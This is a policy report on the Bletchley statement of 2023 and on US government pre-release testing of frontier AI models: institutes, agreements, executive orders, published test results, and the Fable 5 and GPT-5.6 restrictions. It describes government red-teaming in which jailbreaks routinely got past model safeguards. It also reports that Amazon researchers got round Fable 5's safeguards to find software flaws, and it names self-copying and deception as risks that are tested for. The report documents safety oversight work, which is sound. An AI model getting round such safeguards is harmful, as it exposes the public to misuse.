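# The United States and the Bletchley statement on government testing of frontier AI

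## What was agreed at Bletchley Park, and what did the United States bring?

*Safety Testing* (2023), subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", is a short policy paper that the British government published on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten national governments, the European Union and ten AI companies backed it. Its central idea is that governments should ensure that outsiders test the most capable AI models before and after release. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and most of the companies were American.

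A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, and here the tester is a government body unless stated otherwise. Testing before release matters because a developer who learns of a dangerous capability at that stage can still add safeguards or delay the release.

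### The participants

The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also took part. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

This group was much smaller than the one behind the summit's better-known document, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out a day earlier. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union backed the Declaration, but no companies did. It deals mainly with the risks of frontier AI and the need to study them together. On safety testing, it puts a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers. A Chinese vice minister signed the Declaration on the Wednesday, but China was absent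 on the Thursday and did not put its name to the testing plan, according to the Reuters report in the Otago Daily Times, *AI developers and govts agree on testing*.

Some coverage treated the two documents as one. Axios, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), quoted the Declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and then reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and others had "also signed on to the non-binding agreement". The companies appear only in the testing statement, which nobody signed.

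### The text, clause by clause

At the start of the statement, leaders and companies "recognised" the importance of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, which is weaker than agreeing to collaborate. They then announced a shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety and "acknowledged" five things.

They acknowledged that it is critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously before and after deployment, but this clause does not specify who should assess them. The next clause gives developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", which they already had. Deployers and users also share the responsibility.

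In the most important clause, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed within their countries. The wording is loose. A government can see that an evaluation happens without running it, and an external evaluator can be anyone other than the developer, including a private firm. The role applies "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", so a government with no legal power to demand a test can rely on the goodwill of companies and still act within the text. Collaboration with other governments is "as appropriate", and governments take international standards into account "where possible".

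The same clause has the firmest language in the document. The tests "should" address potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that bear on national security, the safety of the population and significant harm to society, and they "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". But "should" expresses an expectation rather than the obligation that "shall" would have expressed.

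The governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public capacity for testing and safety research, but they specify no amount. They "will plan to" share evaluation results with other countries where the model will be deployed, but only "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The government that holds the results presumably decides when that condition is met. The governments' other plans cover best practices, staff exchanges, research collaboration, and shared testing methods that should lead "in due course" to shared standards.

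Only one passage comes close to setting a deadline, and it applies just to the host, Britain. Britain promised that its new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) would build an evaluations process in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. The American institute, which Harris had announced the day before, does not appear in the text.

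The statement is a chair's summary of a discussion. It is unsigned, has no means of enforcement, and does not require any company to hand over a model.

### "Historic agreement"

The politicians who presented the statement used stronger words than the statement itself used. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" but also said the partnership rested on "a series of principles", which is closer to the text. A week later, ministers told Parliament that the summit had produced a "joint agreement" for testing frontier models before and after their release (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

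Reuters likewise reported, in a story carried by NDTV as *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks*, that developers had "agreed to work with governments to test new frontier models before they are released". The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, wrote of "signatories" and listed nine companies, leaving out xAI. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, went further in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, counting among the summit's results an agreement by developers to submit their models to testing, which does not appear in the statement.

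These reports do have some basis, however. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which covers both days, the British chair wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The chair also wrote that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next version of their models, and welcomed their commitments to give UK AISI pre-deployment access and to work with other countries' institutes, "including the US". The companies' promise, as the chair described it, covered one generation of models, and its most specific part concerned Britain. The chair's paraphrase is also weaker evidence than a text with the companies' names under it.

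Several participants suggested, according to the same summary, that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Some also suggested "gates", which would require a developer to prove a model safe before deploying it. The chair left both ideas for later summits. The Associated Press reported in Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The journalist Barry Collins pointed out at the time, in *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit*, that a company would face no punishment for releasing a product without government approval.

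The outcome of Bletchley is probably best described as a "political understanding". A government can break it without breaking any law, but others can still hold that government to what it agreed to.

### Six points to check

The text is specific enough in six places to compare with what a government later did.

1. Each government sees that outside evaluators test the frontier models developed in its country. A private evaluator would do, provided the government had a hand in making the test happen.
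2. The tests take place before deployment and again after it. A government that examined only models already on the market would meet half of this.
3. The tests cover national security, the safety of the population and significant harms to society. A programme confined to cyberattacks and weapons would leave out the last.
4. The government invests in public capacity for testing, which in practice means staff, computing power and a budget.
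5. The government shares the outcomes with countries where the model will be deployed. For a chatbot on sale worldwide that is a long list, and an arrangement with one close ally covers little of it.
6. Governments work towards shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards.

The first point makes the statement largely an American matter, because it places responsibility with the developer's home country. A few months earlier, the Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), had described seven of the companies as American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI brings the total to eight of the ten. Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the same parent company as Google. Australia had no company on the list and could satisfy the first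 point while doing almost nothing. If the United States did nothing, most of the world's frontier models would go without the evaluations the statement describes, unless another government obtained access on its own. The text preserves the right of countries where a model is deployed to protect their own citizens, but it gives them no claim on the developer.

### Voluntary commitments and an executive order

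Harris attended both leaders' sessions on 2 November, the second of which included company heads and was closed to the press. According to the White House account relayed in Green's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (2023), she planned to raise the "full spectrum" of AI risks, the duty of companies to put safety before profit, and American initiatives already under way. Afterwards she spoke to reporters about cooperation between the two countries' institutes and about President Biden's new executive order as a model for other nations. The testing statement does not come up in the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023). The American delegation evidently saw three measures of its own as the main contribution.

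The oldest was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from the seven companies in July 2023. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* shows that they promised internal and external security testing of their systems before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

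Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that complied without disclosing it would score badly, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish anything. The more telling finding is that the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance. The day before the Bletchley sessions, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had called the commitments "an initial step" and asked for legislation, arguing that without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit first.

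The second measure, Executive Order 14110, had legal force. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition covered even models with safeguards, and its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

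Because nobody can tell in advance which models meet such a definition, the order used computing power as a provisional stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

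Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests within 270 days. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

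Section 4.2 required developers only to report their own results. It did not require them to give the government access to a model, or to wait for an answer before releasing it. Sunak had complained at Bletchley that only the companies had been testing their models. The order let officials read the companies' findings but did not change who did the testing. It was also easy to undo, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Its partial successor of 2026, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation.

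### The US AI Safety Institute

The third measure, and the one closest to the statement's purpose, was a public body to do the testing. Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also announced it at the summit. Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the British institute and told the audience that "the private sector must step up", according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The new body (called the US centre here because the government has renamed it twice) sat inside NIST, a Department of Commerce agency that writes measurement and technical standards but does not regulate.

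The institute's founding documents differ in emphasis. The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted it to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", but the tasks it listed were mostly those of a standards agency: developing standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for outside researchers. In the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would also conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming. Its technical guidance would cover subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and privacy, which brought societal harms within its remit, in line with the third of the six points. The guidance was for "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement", so the institute would not do any enforcement itself.

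When it was founded, the institute had no power of its own to compel companies to do anything. No act of Congress had created it, and it supported duties that the executive order had assigned to the Department of Commerce, which could end with the order. It relied mainly on cooperation. On 2 November NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and civil society groups to join a research consortium under cooperative agreements, and pointed to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Access to an unreleased model would depend on the developer's consent. Leading companies gave that consent in agreements that the Department of Commerce (2024) listed among its achievements a year later.

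It had no appropriation of its own either. On 5 January 2024, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to establish it. According to their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2024), NIST would spend the money on experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research centre and the consortium. Congress agreed in the budget for fiscal year 2024, though the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* (2024) put the amount at "up to" $10 million and called it a down payment.

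That money went to NIST, whose total budget fell by more than 10% in the same year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the funding increased. NIST had asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal year 2025, and a letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to grant the full amount.

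## Has the US government tested frontier models before release?

The US government has tested frontier models before release, but it began late and has published little about most of the testing. For almost ten months after Bletchley, the US centre had no agreement giving it access to any company's unreleased models. In that time, Google released Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Anthropic released Claude 3 (March 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), OpenAI released GPT-4o (May), Meta released Llama 3.1 (July) and xAI released Grok-2 (August).

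Britain moved faster than the United States, even with an American model. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and shared the results with the US centre, according to a statement quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post suggests that the British testers probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. Even so, the United States had only received the results, although the Bletchley statement placed the responsibility for testing there.

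### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US centre. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the centre to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. The centre planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

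Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to publish results and no power to delay or block a release. It also does not define a "major" model or specify how long before a release the testers would get access. A test that starts a few days before launch leaves a developer little time to act on the results.

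### The two published tests

The centre and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, that autumn. Both developers received the findings before releasing their models. The two institutes published their reports on 19 November and 18 December. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest, but the reports describe in unusual detail what a government test involved.

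NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The testers compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers only the first three and adds the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. For the o1 test, the centre brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

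The two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the findings. According to their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted their prompts and software and ran the full set.

In many tasks the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools, and the model replied with a command. The program ran that command in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the output. This loop continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

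The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The US centre used 40 challenges from public competitions. UK AISI used 47, of which 32 were its own private designs and so less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. British experts graded the UK AISI challenges by difficulty, using levels that included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

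| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
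| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The scores for improving machine-learning models run from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most improvement humans had achieved). One passage of the o1 report gives the apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

Most of these differences are too small to be very meaningful. The gap between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge out of 40. When the testers ran the upgraded Sonnet again as a comparison for o1, it scored 35% on the same American challenges and 46% at the British apprentice level, up from 36%. The clearest difference was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison did. Otherwise, NIST found its performance largely similar to that of the others.

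For biology, the US centre used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research skills. These five sets contain 1,166 questions, more than half of them about DNA and protein sequences. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it had software tools. Tools also improved o1's performance, particularly on sequences. The report on Sonnet acknowledges that these questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons, the risk that most worries governments. UK AISI ran its own biological tests but did not publish the findings.

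In the safeguard tests, testers tried "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests that it should refuse. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that the US centre used got past the version of Sonnet's safeguards that it tested. UK AISI used both public and private ones and found that testers could routinely get round the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other models.

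The institutes had access to the models for a "limited period" of unspecified length. They warned that real users would have more time to find better techniques, and that the institutes had spent far less on the tasks than hiring a human to do them would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The capability scores are therefore better read as a minimum. Both reports also carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

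Given that disclaimer, the results seem unlikely to have delayed a launch, and there is no sign that they did. NIST's summaries mention no change to either model or its release date. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test took place. In the o1 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI mentions the government evaluations but says they are "not included in this report".

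### From AISI to CAISI

The US centre remained open after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but for a few weeks it looked unlikely to survive. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The reported cuts targeted probationary employees, who made up most of the centre's staff because it was so new. The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before, and NIST had no permanent director either.

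The centre survived, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), although the centre had never had the power to impose standards. In autumn 2026 it received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

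The centre's remit changed more than its testing method. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The focus is on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit omits discrimination and privacy, which the White House had included in 2023, and with them most of the "significant harms to society" in the third of the six points. The omission made less difference in practice than it might seem, because neither of the published 2024 tests had covered those subjects.

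The centre also does new work largely unrelated to releases by American companies. It assesses foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour, and has evaluated systems from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

### Weaknesses found and fixed

The best evidence that government testing has changed a product is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes how both bodies tested the company's defences against jailbreaks over a year. They examined several versions of these defences on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued the work afterwards.

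The testers found various weaknesses, both before and after release. Anthropic fixed some of them individually, and one finding led it to restructure its safeguards. It had given the testers access that ordinary users don't get, including models without safeguards, internal documents, and live data on how its detection systems scored each attempt. At critical times the two sides were in daily contact.

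This is a considerable improvement on the autumn of 2024, when testers reported that safeguards were easy to get around and no fix was on record. It is also the kind of feedback the memoranda had promised. But the account comes from the company, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, and it mostly does not separate American from British findings. It describes improvements to safeguards but no delayed or cancelled release.

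### Five companies and "more than 40" evaluations

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover government evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also allow testing in classified settings. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

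According to the same announcement, the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the only official measure of how much testing the centre has done, and it is a poor one. NIST did not list the models or their developers. The figure follows a sentence about testing both before and after deployment, so it does not show how many evaluations took place before release. It is also unclear whether several rounds of testing on one model count as one evaluation or several.

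The 40 presumably include the tests of the upgraded Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, but most of the 40 are unidentified. An outsider would also need to know how many frontier models American companies released over the same period without any government test, which the announcement does not give.

Five of the ten companies named at Bletchley appear in NIST's two announcements. Google is a sixth if the agreement with its AI laboratory covers Google's own models.

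| Company named at Bletchley | Home country | Access agreement with the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | United States | Not named in either announcement |
| Anthropic | United States | 29 August 2024, since updated |
| Google | United States | 5 May 2026, through Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (US parent) | 5 May 2026 |
| Inflection AI | United States | Not named in either announcement |
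| Meta | United States | None as of 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | 5 May 2026 |
| Mistral AI | France | Not named in either announcement |
| OpenAI | United States | 29 August 2024, since updated |
| xAI | United States | 5 May 2026 |

The important gaps are Meta and Amazon. The statement makes France responsible for Mistral's models, so the United States is not at fault for Mistral's absence. Inflection's absence matters little because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

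In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review. Meta was by then the only major American developer that had not agreed to do so, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The quotation in the headline of *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggests that an agreement was close. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

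That autumn, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. It is not an agreement to give the US centre a model before release.

Amazon's position is harder to judge. Stanciuc's description of Meta as the last holdout implies either that Amazon had agreed to reviews or that it did not count as a major developer. The second reading became harder to defend on 1 December 2026, when Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which it calls a "frontier open-weights model", meaning that anyone can download and run it. By Amazon's figures, Ergo beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering benchmark but falls far behind on a scientific one. Testing before release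 matters more for open-weights models because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

More companies may also be participating than the announcements suggest. The NSA has taken a key role in the government's newer voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

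### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The US centre runs on about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That implies a British budget of around $80 million, although nearly all the leading Western developers are American. Congress allowed the US centre up to $10 million in 2024, and since then the number of companies with announced agreements has risen from none to five. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

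The budget is small, and leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days. The Associated Press wrote that the department had fired Burns, but Mitchell reported that it had changed its mind while he was still being hired. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

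His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

In early November, when Raman was still doing both jobs, the Associated Press reported that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let political considerations influence the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

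## Can the US government require a test or hold back a release?

The US government has no general power to make a developer submit a frontier model for testing, but in practice it can hold back a release. It did so twice in June 2026. The Department of Commerce used export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just launched, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both came within weeks of an executive order that made the testing system explicitly voluntary.

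### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it deals with defending computer networks, but Section 3 concerns government access to frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a process. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has four steps:

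1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director (who leads cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
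3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government's window closes when the trusted partners receive the model, which happens before public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before its launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer who gave the government access for two days would still be within the framework. Press accounts often describe the window as running up to public release instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* counts the 30 days back from "general release", and Fortune (2026) counts them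 from "broader release".

The order covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although the US centre could still examine it under its separate agreements with developers.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing. Section 5 leaves intact any powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control, which Commerce used ten days later.

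In July, the Congressional Research Service identified three potential gaps in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, a White House official confirmed only that the framework was complete and that talks on next steps were under way.

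By September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the review framework to be published. The large companies had read the rules, but most open-source developers had not. Stan (2026) considered this an unfair benefit to the large companies in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and developers who have never read it can't easily prepare for it.

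The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. The framework's text still appears to be unpublished, and there is no public list of the companies that have joined.

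### A pact on self-policing

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which has four voluntary steps. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

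The pact adds little to government testing because participation is voluntary and an auditor who checks a company's controls does not necessarily test its models. Microsoft and Amazon, which both backed the Bletchley statement, did not sign the pact. But the pact says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

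In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden capabilities.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

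The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It had also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The Center for AI Safety, however, pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the government had reason to worry.

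The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Before this one became public, Lawfare judged that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the action.

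Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. A user receives answers but never the model's weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay doubts this would succeed, because BIS has previously held that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

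On 26 June, Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

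Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless requests. Anthropic reported that the government's own testers at the US centre had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the order, and considered them "extraordinarily strong".

### GPT-5.6

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. It was the first time the government had made such a request before an American model's launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every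 relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

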